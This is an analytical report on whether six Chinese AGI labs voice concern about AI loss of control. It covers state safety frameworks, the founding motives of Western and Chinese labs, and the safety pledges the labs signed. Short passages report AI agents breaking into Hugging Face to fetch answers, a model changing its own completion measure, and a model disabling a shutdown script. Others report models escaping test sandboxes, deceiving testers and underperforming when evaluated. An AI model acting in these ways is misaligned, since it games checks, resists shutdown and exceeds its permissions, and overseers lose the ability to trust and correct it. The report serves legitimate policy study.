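# Whether Chinese labs committed to AGI voice concern about loss of control

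## What counts as AGI ambition and as concern about loss of control

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do. Six Chinese companies name it as their goal: DeepSeek, Zhipu (which calls itself Z.ai abroad), Moonshot AI, MiniMax, StepFun and Alibaba. Some researchers in China and the West warn that such systems could escape human control and, at worst, cause human extinction. Outsiders have much less evidence about whether the six companies take that danger seriously than about whether they want to build AGI.

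| Company | Founded | Main models | Stated goal | Listed or private (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2023 | DeepSeek V and R series | AGI | Private |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 2019 | GLM | AGI | Listed in Hong Kong |
| Moonshot AI | 2023 | Kimi | AGI | Private |
| MiniMax | 2021 | MiniMax M series | AGI | Listed in Hong Kong |
| StepFun | 2023 | Step | AGI | Private |
| Alibaba | 1999 | Qwen | AGI, then superintelligence | Listed in New York and Hong Kong |

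Any company can mention AGI in its mission statement. A company shows ambition more clearly by training its own large models and trying to match the world's best, when it could have built products on someone else's. All six labs train their own. Many Western observers doubted for some years that Chinese firms cared about the frontier, which The Wire China calls a misconception. It traces the misconception to Beijing's emphasis on putting AI to work in the economy. Analysts took that emphasis as a sign that China was "not AGI-pilled" ("AGI-pilled" is slang for convinced that AGI is coming), but a lab's priorities can differ from the government's.

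People who accept that the ambition is real still disagree about what follows from it. On one view, anyone who truly expects AGI must fear it to some degree. A system that can work unsupervised for weeks, acquire what it needs and do original research is valuable, but the same abilities would make it hard to stop if it pursued the wrong goal. A commentary from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) is consistent with this view. It places DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, and Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie in an emerging consensus with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, on the grounds that Liang and Tang discuss AGI together with safety evaluation and responsible deployment.

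The other view holds that the two beliefs are separate, because expecting AGI leads to fearing it only with further premises, such as that control gets harder as capability grows and that ordinary engineering will not solve the problem along the way. A founder can reject either premise and still sincerely believe in AGI, or accept both and think the danger too distant to act on. A major state-affiliated think tank took roughly the last position. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, a brief from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, the think tank acknowledged that AGI could bring loss of control but ranked the risk as a medium-to-low priority because it thought loss of control unlikely in the near term.

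If belief in AGI leads to fear of losing control of it, the labs most committed to AGI should also do the most to prevent that loss. If the two are unrelated, a lab's caution should depend more on other things, such as its regulators, customers and staff.

### The terms

Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses people in every field. An AGI might do a chemist's job as well as a chemist, while a superintelligence would outdo every chemist, lawyer and general at their own work.

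Loss of control means AI systems acting outside human oversight in ways people cannot easily stop or reverse. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which an AI evades its creators, acquires resources and copies itself to gain power. *当AI开始自己升级自己，人类如何握住方向盘？* (张, 2026), an article on self-improving AI, recounts a far smaller incident from July 2026 that has some of the same features. In its account, AI agents at OpenAI found that downloading the answers to their task was quicker than working them out, and several of them together broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to get the answers.

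Misuse is harm that people do with an AI system that follows their instructions, as when a terrorist group uses a chatbot to help make a biological weapon. Both misuse and loss of control can lead to catastrophe, which *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* associates with damage of at least billions of dollars. But they need different remedies. A filter that refuses questions about pathogens, for example, does little to stop an agent that ignores its instructions.

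Alignment is work on making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Ma Xingjun, a researcher at Fudan University whom 张 interviewed, described a failure of alignment. In Ma's experiments, an AI would report a task as complete, but the researchers would check and find that it had changed the measure of completion. People can evidently be concerned about control without believing in an apocalypse. Ma regards AI as a tool and finds talk of AI doom exaggerated, but leads a team working on safe self-improvement because a failure that occurs once in ten thousand cases may be severe.

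Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces their more capable successors. *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), describes OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex as a partial case because OpenAI used early versions of the model to monitor and debug its own training. The essay says no public example has reached the complete form, in which a system would find its own weaknesses, propose and make changes, and test the results with less human help each round. People would then have fewer chances to notice that something had gone wrong.

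An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Hugging Face used one, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, to investigate the July break-in. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful for the work. Openness also means that a developer cannot recall a released model or repair every copy.

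### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". In English, "safety" usually refers to preventing a system from going wrong by itself, and "security" to protecting it from attackers. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), the official English text of a speech, China's president, Xi Jinping, asks how to ensure "security" when algorithms take part in decisions. The newsletter Sinocism's translation of the same speech, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), uses "safety". Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, uses both words in the title *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

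The ambiguity affects how to read a company's claims. A "safety" team at a Chinese firm may work on cybersecurity, or on keeping a chatbot's answers politically acceptable. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese political language, examined a generative AI standard that the authorities issued in March 2025. The standard requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, refresh it monthly and guard against 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. When the group put a sample question about Taiwan's democratisation to a Zhipu model, the model answered that no such process existed, which may well count as a safe answer under the standard.

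Analysts disagree about how far Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety overlap. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found a "surprising consensus" on safeguards in the pledge that Chinese companies signed in December 2024. China Media Project objects that ten of the pledge's 17 signatories also helped to draft the content standard, and so probably read "safety" in the party's sense. That is a good reason to read the pledge with caution, but it doesn't show that "safety" can only have that meaning. According to the summary of Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech* (2026), a conversation between two specialists in Chinese technology policy, China's safety community has shifted its focus from bias and deepfakes towards weapons and loss of control. Each "safety" claim is best judged by what the company tested or changed.

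### What the state has put on record

A Chinese company must file its model with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before legally launching it, so it has good reason to stay close to official vocabulary when it discusses these risks. That vocabulary has included loss of control (*shikong*, 失控) for some time.

The *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) from TC260, a national standards committee on cybersecurity, includes loss of control in a broad list of *anquan* (safety and security) risks and countermeasures. The list also includes restrictions on chip exports. Its last risk, under "ethical risks", is the possibility of AI "autonomously acquiring external resources, conducting self-replication", becoming self-aware and trying to seize control from humans. This risk is described in one sentence, as a future danger.

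Version 2.0, published in September 2025, says more about loss of control. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes a new passage on sudden "leaps" in intelligence that could come before such a struggle for control, and reports a new governing principle of trustworthy application and preventing loss of control. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) adds that the committee proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. It also notes that Alibaba appears in the acknowledgements, so at least one of the six companies contributed to the text. Sheehan and Singer are cautious about how much weight to give the document, since it lists nearly thirty risks and is not binding, and control of political content has driven China's binding AI rules.

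TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released on 14 September 2026, no longer treats loss of control as only a future risk. Its preface says that AI already shows a self-accelerating tendency through recursive self-improvement, and that people need to watch whether its speed and direction outrun their foresight and control. Alongside familiar defects inherent to models, such as made-up answers, the framework now lists taking system permissions without authorisation, deceiving testers and refusing instructions. It cites industry reports of a model that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and of others that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to raise their scores. The framework also makes promoting innovation the first priority. It is guidance, although Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar, called it a ruler that regulators can hold up against a company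 in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a state television programme.

Between the second and third versions, China's top leader, Xi Jinping, took up the subject. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) quotes him telling the country's scientists on 8 July 2026 that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". On 17 July, opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai, he called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that AI is "always under human control". The speech also included, near the end, a call to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

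Analysts disagree about what Xi meant. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), takes his words as a warning that AI could escape human control. MIRI is an American group that has long warned of extinction from AI, and it compiled the memo to show that China is willing to coordinate. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's specialist forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, describes the speech as Xi's first known mention of losing control of AI specifically, but finds it unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment as the international safety community understands it. "Control" in Chinese policy can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay in the party's main theory journal, published the day before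 the speech, leaned towards a broad idea of preserving human judgement and power. In the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic, now that China wants credibility as a leader in AI governance.

Two details in the texts weigh somewhat against the doubt. First, Xi spoke of "inherent and secondary" risks, which are categories from the frameworks, and version 2.0 had already listed AI vying with humans for control among the secondary ones. That list also includes job losses and strain on electricity supplies, so the phrase alone is weak evidence. Second, in September, after the DigiChina forum, TC260 repeated Xi's sentence about human control almost word for word, under the heading of preventing loss of control, and tied it to agents whose behaviour gets out of hand. The officials who turn speeches into standards therefore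 read the sentence as including misbehaving models. Whether Xi had them in mind is unknown. In May 2026, a speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that AI safety was under discussion and that Beijing had not made up its mind, which still seems about right.

The companies can therefore mention loss of control without breaking a taboo, but calling for everyone to slow down is riskier. When Anthropic, the American AI company, did so in September 2026, the state newspaper Global Times attacked the call as a "Cold War" tactic, according to a headline in The Straits Times.

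### Five kinds of evidence

Statements are the weakest evidence of a lab's concern. An interview can show that a founder knows the argument and which danger comes to mind, but not that anyone at the company acts on it. Samm Sacks, another contributor to DigiChina's forum, observed that officials at the Shanghai conference were sending signals that companies would interpret and might profit from following. A warning from 2023 is therefore better evidence of what a founder thinks than the same warning made a week after Xi's speech.

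Signed commitments are a little stronger, because they tie a company to a specific text and let outsiders check what it did afterwards. Companies in China and the West signed several pledges in 2024. But vague promises are easy to keep, and refusing to sign can be awkward when a government or an industry body is collecting the signatures.

Published alignment research is evidence of concern because it takes staff and computing power away from other work and shows that someone competent has thought about the problem. But much of it also improves the product. For example, customers want a coding agent that fixes the program instead of rewriting the test. A paper on whether models resist shutdown has less commercial use, so it is stronger evidence of concern.

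Tests for dangerous capabilities go further. Before release, the developer checks whether its model can, for example, copy itself to another machine or help an amateur make a pathogen. A company that does this and publishes the results has looked for evidence that its model is dangerous, but the testing doesn't show how the company would respond if it found any. A clean result can also mislead because, as TC260 notes, some models deliberately perform worse when they detect an evaluation. When an outside body runs the tests, the results reveal little about the developer's attitude.

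The strongest evidence of concern is a safety step that gives up capability, speed, money or reputation, such as delaying a release or keeping the weights private. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, in its autumn 2026 issues, lists two possible examples: Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's curbs on the cyberattack skills of its Kimi models. The motives for such steps still need checking, because a company may stage a release when it is short of chips, and curbs on hacking skills are aimed primarily at misuse.

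Often a lab has said nothing about loss of control that could be graded. This may be because nobody there worries about it, or because the lab has few staff and publishes only technical reports. It may discuss the matter with regulators in private. Its managers may be busy with other concerns. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* describes people in the Chinese industry in spring 2026 as occupied mainly with American chip restrictions, model filing and content compliance. Labs also have a commercial motive for silence. Washington is reportedly considering ways to shut Chinese open-weight models out of the American market, and a Chinese lab that announced its models might escape control would give it an argument for doing so.

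A lab's silence about loss of control still counts as evidence, though it counts for little if the lab rarely speaks in public about anything. It counts for more if the lab gives long interviews about AGI, and for more again after September 2024. By then the Chinese state had acknowledged the risk in writing, so it was harder to believe that a lab was silent because the subject was too sensitive.

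## Why the labs were founded, in China and in the West

Several of the best-known Western AI labs were founded by people who thought AGI might be catastrophic and wanted careful people to build it first. The founders of the Chinese labs mostly pursued AGI as a scientific problem or a business, and hardly mentioned danger in their early statements. But some Western labs had no safety motive either, and those that had one have since given up many of their original safeguards.

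### Western labs that began with fear of AGI

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, when few scientists would talk about AGI in public. In a 2011 interview, Legg ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, ahead of an engineered pathogen. He said the chance that badly made AI would wipe out humanity within a year or so of reaching human level might be 5% or 50%, and that nobody had a good estimate. He also doubted that anyone could make such a system safe before knowing roughly how it would work, which gives people worried about AI a reason to help build it.

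Legg told TIME that he often talked to job applicants about how soon AGI could arrive and what risks it could pose, to see how they reacted. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, said her conversations with Legg had left her worried about her children's future.

DeepMind's first money came through people with similar worries. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher who warned early that AI could destroy humanity, hosted an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky there, and Yudkowsky introduced them both to the investor Peter Thiel, according to *Book Review*, a post on the Substack Millicosm about *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind. Thiel was also paying for the conference, according to LittleSis, a database of ties among powerful people. His reasons for investing seem to have had little to do with safety.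 Another *Book review* of Mallaby's history, on the forum LessWrong, says that Thiel liked the company partly because it was contrarian, and stopped investing by late 2012 because it had become too expensive and too mainstream.

Hassabis hoped to manage the danger by gathering the best developers into one team, a sort of Manhattan Project for AI, so that nobody would have to race. When the founders sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, Suleyman pressed hardest for an ethics and safety board. The board met at Elon Musk's company SpaceX, with Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman as guests. In Mallaby's telling, Hassabis felt the two men had listened to DeepMind's plans and then double-crossed him by backing a rival, OpenAI.

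Other safeguards at DeepMind have weakened. According to the commentary *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, Google has agreed to let the US Department of War use its models for almost anything, including autonomous weapons, although Hassabis had sold DeepMind on condition that nothing of the kind would happen. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher, tried to stop the agreement, failed and resigned. Military use is a different problem from loss of control, but the episode suggests that a founder's conditions may do little to bind an owner a decade later. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive but is staying with the company, Bonk (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down*. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, describes the change as part of a restructuring that followed delayed models and senior departures.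 Hassabis's concern has weakened less than the safeguards. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* also describes his proposal for a US government body to set standards for frontier AI companies.

OpenAI's founders announced their lab in December 2015 as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges. Musk and Sam Altman were its co-chairs, and Thiel and Hoffman were among the donors. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), published the same day, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) both quote the founders as wanting AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". The sentence on the company's own website now ends "as possible" (OpenAI, 2015). It's unclear when or why "safely" was removed, and an editor may simply have been tidying the sentence. Both versions include a more important passage, in which the founders wrote that it was hard to imagine how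 much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly", which covers both faulty systems and misuse.

OpenAI went further in its 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI worried that the late stages of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. Typically, this would apply if the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI could easily avoid keeping the promise, since it would judge which rivals qualified, but companies rarely put such a promise in writing.

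OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) cited two features of the company's structure as protection against bad incentives: the promise to assist a safer project, and a cap on shareholders' earnings. OpenAI dropped the cap in October 2025, when it reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Altman's *Our principles* (2026) omits the promise, as Desmarais (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what's changing*. The charter is still on OpenAI's website, so the company hasn't formally withdrawn the promise. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other labs to solve serious alignment problems "before proceeding further". But he doesn't say what would trigger such a period, and he gives more space to the danger of a handful of companies controlling superintelligence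 than to the danger of humans losing control of it.

The people who were supposed to enforce caution at OpenAI lost influence too. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. Earlier that year OpenAI had set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control systems smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders resigned.

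By then another group of worried staff, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, had left OpenAI after disagreements about the company's direction, including safety. They founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation, and later gave a trust with no financial stake in it the power to choose some of the directors. In 2023 Anthropic published one of the first frontier safety frameworks, which are developers' plans for naming dangerous capabilities, testing for them and responding if they appear. It has since loosened some of the framework's promises, and is now one of the main competitors in the kind of race that the charter warned about. According to Desmarais, it was worth $800 billion by April 2026, level with OpenAI.

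Fear of AGI therefore increased the number of labs racing towards it. Hassabis wanted a single project, Musk didn't trust Google with AGI, and the Amodeis lost confidence in OpenAI. This rivalry also contributed to the release of ChatGPT, which did more than anything to start the commercial race. According to the LessWrong *Book review*, OpenAI hurried it out because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar. Five months after the release, Hassabis told Mallaby that it was "wartime". Founding a lab for safety reasons doesn't guarantee restraint, though the founders did make promises that outsiders can hold the labs to.

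### Western labs without that history, and xAI

Facebook, now Meta, opened its AI research laboratory in 2013 under Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who has long dismissed the idea that AI will take over. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, offered more money for DeepMind than Google did. According to the *Book review*, Hassabis turned him down because Zuckerberg couldn't see that AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. Zuckerberg publicly made AGI the company's goal only in January 2024, so Meta, much like Alibaba, was an established business that adopted the goal late.

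Arthur Mensch, who had worked at DeepMind, founded Mistral in Paris in 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix from Meta. They offered Europe its own supplier of open-weight models. Mensch has compared talk of AGI to belief in God and says he believes in neither AGI nor God. He evidently didn't adopt the outlook of DeepMind's founders while working there, which is weak evidence against the idea that people come to fear AGI simply by working with others who fear it.

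It is harder to tell whether concern about loss of control led Musk to found his own lab, xAI. He had warned about AI since at least 2014, and was appalled when Larry Page, Google's co-founder, called it "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and he set up xAI the same month. That July he said its purpose was to understand the true nature of the universe, and argued that a very curious AI would be safe because it would find humanity interesting. This argument does address loss of control, but it is weak, since a curious AI might also find it interesting to experiment on people. Musk also feared that a big corporation would control AI, but he has since merged xAI into his own trillion-dollar conglomerate.

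### How the Chinese labs began

| Lab | Grew out of | Founder or leader | Slogan or stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | High-Flyer, a hedge fund | Liang Wenfeng | Unravel the mystery of AGI with curiosity |
| Zhipu | A Tsinghua University laboratory | Tang Jie, Zhang Peng | Make machines think like humans |
| Moonshot AI | Academic research and an earlier start-up | Yang Zhilin | Find the best way to turn energy into intelligence |
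| MiniMax | SenseTime, a computer-vision company | Yan Junjie | Intelligence with everyone |
| StepFun | Microsoft's research and engineering in Asia | Jiang Daxin | Multiply each person's possibilities tenfold |
| Qwen | Alibaba Cloud | Zhou Jingren | A model for Alibaba's products and cloud customers |

DeepSeek's founding is the best documented, because Liang explained it at length. In May 2023, the month High-Flyer named the new company, he gave his first public interview, which 于 (2023) published as *The Madness of High-Flyer*. High-Flyer, a fund that trades by computer model, had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips by 2021, far more than its trading needed. Asked why a fund would build large AI models, Liang answered that AGI was "probably one of the hardest things we can do next", so for his team it was "a question of how, not why".

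Liang said his main reason was curiosity. He wanted to test his suspicion that human thought is essentially a process in language, in which case something like human intelligence could emerge from a language model. He said he probably couldn't find a commercial reason for the work and compared the chips to a piano, which a family buys because it can afford one and has people who are eager to play. When Yu asked how to tell real believers in AI from speculators, Liang said believers were more likely to buy chips in bulk, and didn't mention fear of AI as a sign of belief.

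Neither 于 nor Liang mentions danger from AI in the interview. Most of 于's questions were about money, chips and hiring, so the omission is partly the interviewer's. But the subject was in the news, since the open letter that Musk signed had appeared two months earlier, and Liang had several natural openings to bring it up. When he explained why DeepSeek would share its results, he said he didn't want a few people and companies to monopolise the technology. OpenAI's founders had said much the same in 2015 but had added the word "safely". When 于 asked what he required of recruits, Liang named passion and solid basic skills and said nothing else was that important, whereas Legg had used interviews to raise the risks.

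DeepSeek's mission statement also does not mention safety, competition or what is at stake for humanity, as ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* points out. The absence of a charter like OpenAI's is weaker evidence than it seems, because Liang dislikes written principles of any sort. He told 于 that High-Flyer had no written corporate culture because written things get in the way of innovation. But the leaked minutes of his four-hour meeting with investors in 2026 do not mention the dangers of AGI either, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*.

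People driven by curiosity can still fear what they are building. Hassabis also thinks of himself as a pure scientist who values knowledge for its own sake. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, once said he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton replied that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". Liang may have similar private worries, but he didn't mention the danger when he was explaining himself most freely, whereas DeepMind's founders raised it with recruits and with their buyer.

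The other five labs have no comparable founding text in wide circulation. None of their slogans mentions danger, but slogans are too short to discuss it, and a founder who promises to make machines think like humans may or may not expect to control them. The labs' origins are better evidence of what the founders wanted.

Zhipu came out of Tsinghua's computer-science department, and the university still holds 3.5% of the company, according to WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), a report on the people and money behind Chinese AI. Tang Jie's laboratory there had spent years building systems that organise scientific knowledge, and the company was a way to develop and sell that research. Yang Zhilin, who studied at Tsinghua and then at Carnegie Mellon, had helped invent methods that let language models handle longer texts before he founded Moonshot. Of the five founding stories, Yang's is the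 closest to Liang's, because he was a researcher pursuing a hard problem he had already worked on.

Yan Junjie was a vice-president at SenseTime, whose products include facial recognition, before he left to start MiniMax in 2021. Jiang Daxin was a senior executive at Microsoft in China before he co-founded StepFun. Qwen began inside Alibaba Cloud, which launched it in April 2023 as a model for the group's own products and for its customers. Alibaba began talking about superintelligence two and a half years later.

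The founding dates may explain some of this. DeepSeek, Moonshot and StepFun all began after ChatGPT had shown that the method worked. DeepMind's founders could imagine being the only serious group in the field and deciding how humanity met AGI. A Chinese founder in 2023 was trying to catch up with OpenAI, with fewer chips, and could reasonably suppose that any AGI disaster would happen in California first. Liang's early plan was to reproduce GPT-4 and study its mysteries along the way. But Anthropic was also well behind others when it began in 2021, so a late start didn't prevent a lab from worrying.

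### The network that the Chinese founders lacked

In 2015, a Westerner who feared AGI could make a career of working on the problem. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had supplied the arguments, and the Singularity Summit had brought believers and investors together. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, by the American charity evaluator GiveWell, considered the problem as a possible cause to fund. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, funded research institutes on the subject and in 2021 led Anthropic's first large round of investment. The circle was small enough that Thiel, Musk and Hoffman each had a part in the early history of both DeepMind and OpenAI.

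In *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled*, an essay from September 2025, Afra writes that China has no equivalent of Yudkowsky or Tallinn, nor of Hassabis or Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's first research director, who build AI and also describe frightening futures for it. Afra says Chinese technologists tend to treat AI as a tool and to talk about AGI without believing in it. Liang at least doesn't fit that description, and Afra thinks the mood has been changing since DeepSeek's success.

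The Chinese founders did have a close network of their own, built around research skill and capital. WireScreen analysed The Wire China's February 2025 list of 52 leading figures in Chinese AI. Four in five held doctorates, and sixteen had worked at Microsoft, most of them at its Beijing laboratory, Microsoft Research Asia. The labs also share investors. Tencent has invested in DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun, and the venture firm HongShan has invested in four of them. A young researcher in this network could easily find a mentor, an employer and a backer, but probably not one who would ask how the founders planned to keep control of an AGI.

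Some Chinese scientists did worry, and a few of them, such as Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, are on the same list. But they worked in universities and state institutes, and their best-known warnings came in 2023 or later, when most of the labs already existed. No Chinese lab is known to have started because its founders agreed with them.

The founders had probably encountered the argument. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in Chinese in 2015, and Yang and Jiang had worked or studied among Americans for years. Afra says Chinese founders study Silicon Valley closely and know far more about it than people there know about them. But they lacked people around them who took the argument seriously and had jobs or money to offer.

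They also had a reason to avoid grand talk of any kind. After Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, criticised Chinese regulators in 2020, the authorities stopped the planned $300 billion listing of its financial affiliate, Ant. A wider campaign against technology companies followed in 2021. According to Afra, many founders became afraid of saying the wrong thing in public, and large companies spoke of compliance and stability instead of distant futures. Someone starting a lab in those years might well have kept quiet about human extinction, whatever they thought of it. This explanation fits Alibaba and MiniMax better than DeepSeek, since Liang told a journalist in 2023 that he was building AGI out of curiosity and had no business case for it.

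### Founding motive as an explanation

These histories suggest the hypothesis that a lab's founding motive explains how seriously it later takes loss of control. If so, labs that began with fear of AGI should do more about the danger than equally capable labs that began with curiosity or commerce, even after years of competition. One plausible reason is that founders who worry recruit people who worry, and some of those people object when commercial pressure grows, as Turner did at DeepMind. Written promises may also help, because a company that breaks one attracts criticism that a company without promises avoids.

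Motive overlaps with nationality. None of the six Chinese labs seems to have been founded out of concern for safety, but they also share a government, a shortage of chips and a position behind the American leaders, any of which could explain a lack of concern. The Western exceptions help to separate these causes. If motive matters most, Meta and Mistral should behave more like DeepSeek than like Anthropic. xAI could show whether a founder's fear is enough, or whether it has to be built into a charter, a safety team or some other check that the founder can't easily ignore. The hypothesis also implies that the six Chinese labs should differ little from one another, so if Zhipu, for example, does much more about loss of control than DeepSeek, the cause is probably something that happened after the labs were founded.

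## The safety commitments Chinese labs have signed, and whether they kept them

Four of the six Chinese labs have signed at least one public safety pledge. Zhipu and MiniMax signed both the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments launched at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the commitments that China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) launched that December. DeepSeek and Alibaba signed only the Chinese pledge, and Moonshot and StepFun signed neither.

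| Lab | Seoul commitments | AIIA commitments | Frontier safety framework by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | No | Yes | None |
| Zhipu | Yes, May 2024 | Yes | None, though one source disagrees |
| Moonshot AI | No | No | None |
| MiniMax | Yes, February 2025 | Yes | None |
| StepFun | No | No | None |
| Alibaba | No | Yes | None |

### What a Seoul signer promises

Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to assess the risks of its most advanced models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. Each also promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, to explain how it will keep its models below them, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it can't. Each company was to publish a safety framework covering all this before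 the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

A lab might decide, for example, that no model should be able to copy itself to outside servers without permission. It would then say in advance which safeguards it would add if a model gained that ability, test each new model for it, and shelve the model if the safeguards didn't work.

The commitments give signers a lot of discretion. They never mention loss of control, so a company could comply by setting thresholds only for bioweapons and hacking. They cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a lab some months behind the Americans could consider itself exempt. Signers may also change their approach if they publicly explain why. The commitments are voluntary, and there is no penalty for breaking them.

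Still, a company that signs the commitments publicly accepts that it might one day have to stop. The UK government emphasized this at the time, announcing that companies "including from China and the UAE" had agreed not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original 16 signers.

Two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and the investor Kai-Fu Lee's start-up 01.AI, joined on 7 February 2025 (MLex, 2025). The chipmaker Nvidia and Magic, a Californian start-up trying to build AGI, joined the same day, which brought the total to 20. The deadline for a framework was the Paris summit, three days later, so the newcomers had almost no time to meet it.

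The four AGI labs that stayed out did not necessarily lack interest, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), which reports that the summit's organisers had approached Chinese companies beforehand. Singer hoped that more of them would sign in time for Paris, but of the labs covered here, only MiniMax did.

### The Chinese pledge of December 2024

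On 24 December 2024, seventeen companies endorsed *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), a pledge from the China AI Industry Alliance (AIIA). China's industry ministry guides the alliance, which works closely with the ministry's think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). The signers are DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, Alibaba and its affiliate Ant, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, ByteDance's cloud business Volcano Engine, iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii, Fourth Paradigm, the security company 360, China Mobile and China Telecom's AI subsidiary. The English version translates DeepSeek's Chinese name as "DeepQuest" and gives MiniMax's as "Xiyu", so readers can easily miss these two AGI labs.

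The pledge had six clauses. A revision in July 2025 changed one and added another.

| Clause | What signers promised in December 2024 | Change in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Management | Put a named leader and a specialist team in charge of safety, set risk baselines, and take suitable precautions with open-source releases | None of substance |
| 2. Testing | Have experts attack each model before release or update, and check its reliability in fields such as medicine, finance and law | None of substance |
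| 3. Data | Detect poisoned training data, encrypt operational data and control access to it | None of substance |
| 4. Infrastructure | Monitor hardware and software, run penetration tests and prepare for security incidents | None of substance |
| 5. Transparency | Disclose safety measures, and tell the public what a model can do, where it falls short and what risks it carries | None of substance |
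| 6. Frontier research | Assess bias, discrimination or "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, and share the findings | Assess and prevent misuse in high-risk settings |
| 7. International cooperation | No such clause | Join international dialogues, share good practice and teach AI skills |

The phrase "uncontrollable elements" is the closest the 2024 text comes to mentioning loss of control. It appears once, next to bias and discrimination. Signers promise only to assess the problem, so a company could satisfy the clause by studying whether a warehouse robot's stop button always works.

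The "risk baselines" in the first clause sound a little like Seoul's thresholds, but each company sets its own, and the Chinese wording requires only that they suit the company's practical needs. The commitments set no consequence for a model that falls short of a baseline. They also don't require signers to stop training a dangerous model, keep it from the public, or publish a framework.

The omission was probably deliberate. Singer concluded from similar and even identical language in the two pledges that Seoul had directly inspired the Chinese text. If he is right, its drafters had read the passages on thresholds and halting and left them out. He suggests that red lines looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted AI to help the economy and was trying to reassure technology companies after its earlier crackdown on them. The Chinese pledge goes further in some other respects, with fuller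 provisions on securing data and infrastructure and a line on open-source releases, which matter a great deal for labs that give their models away.

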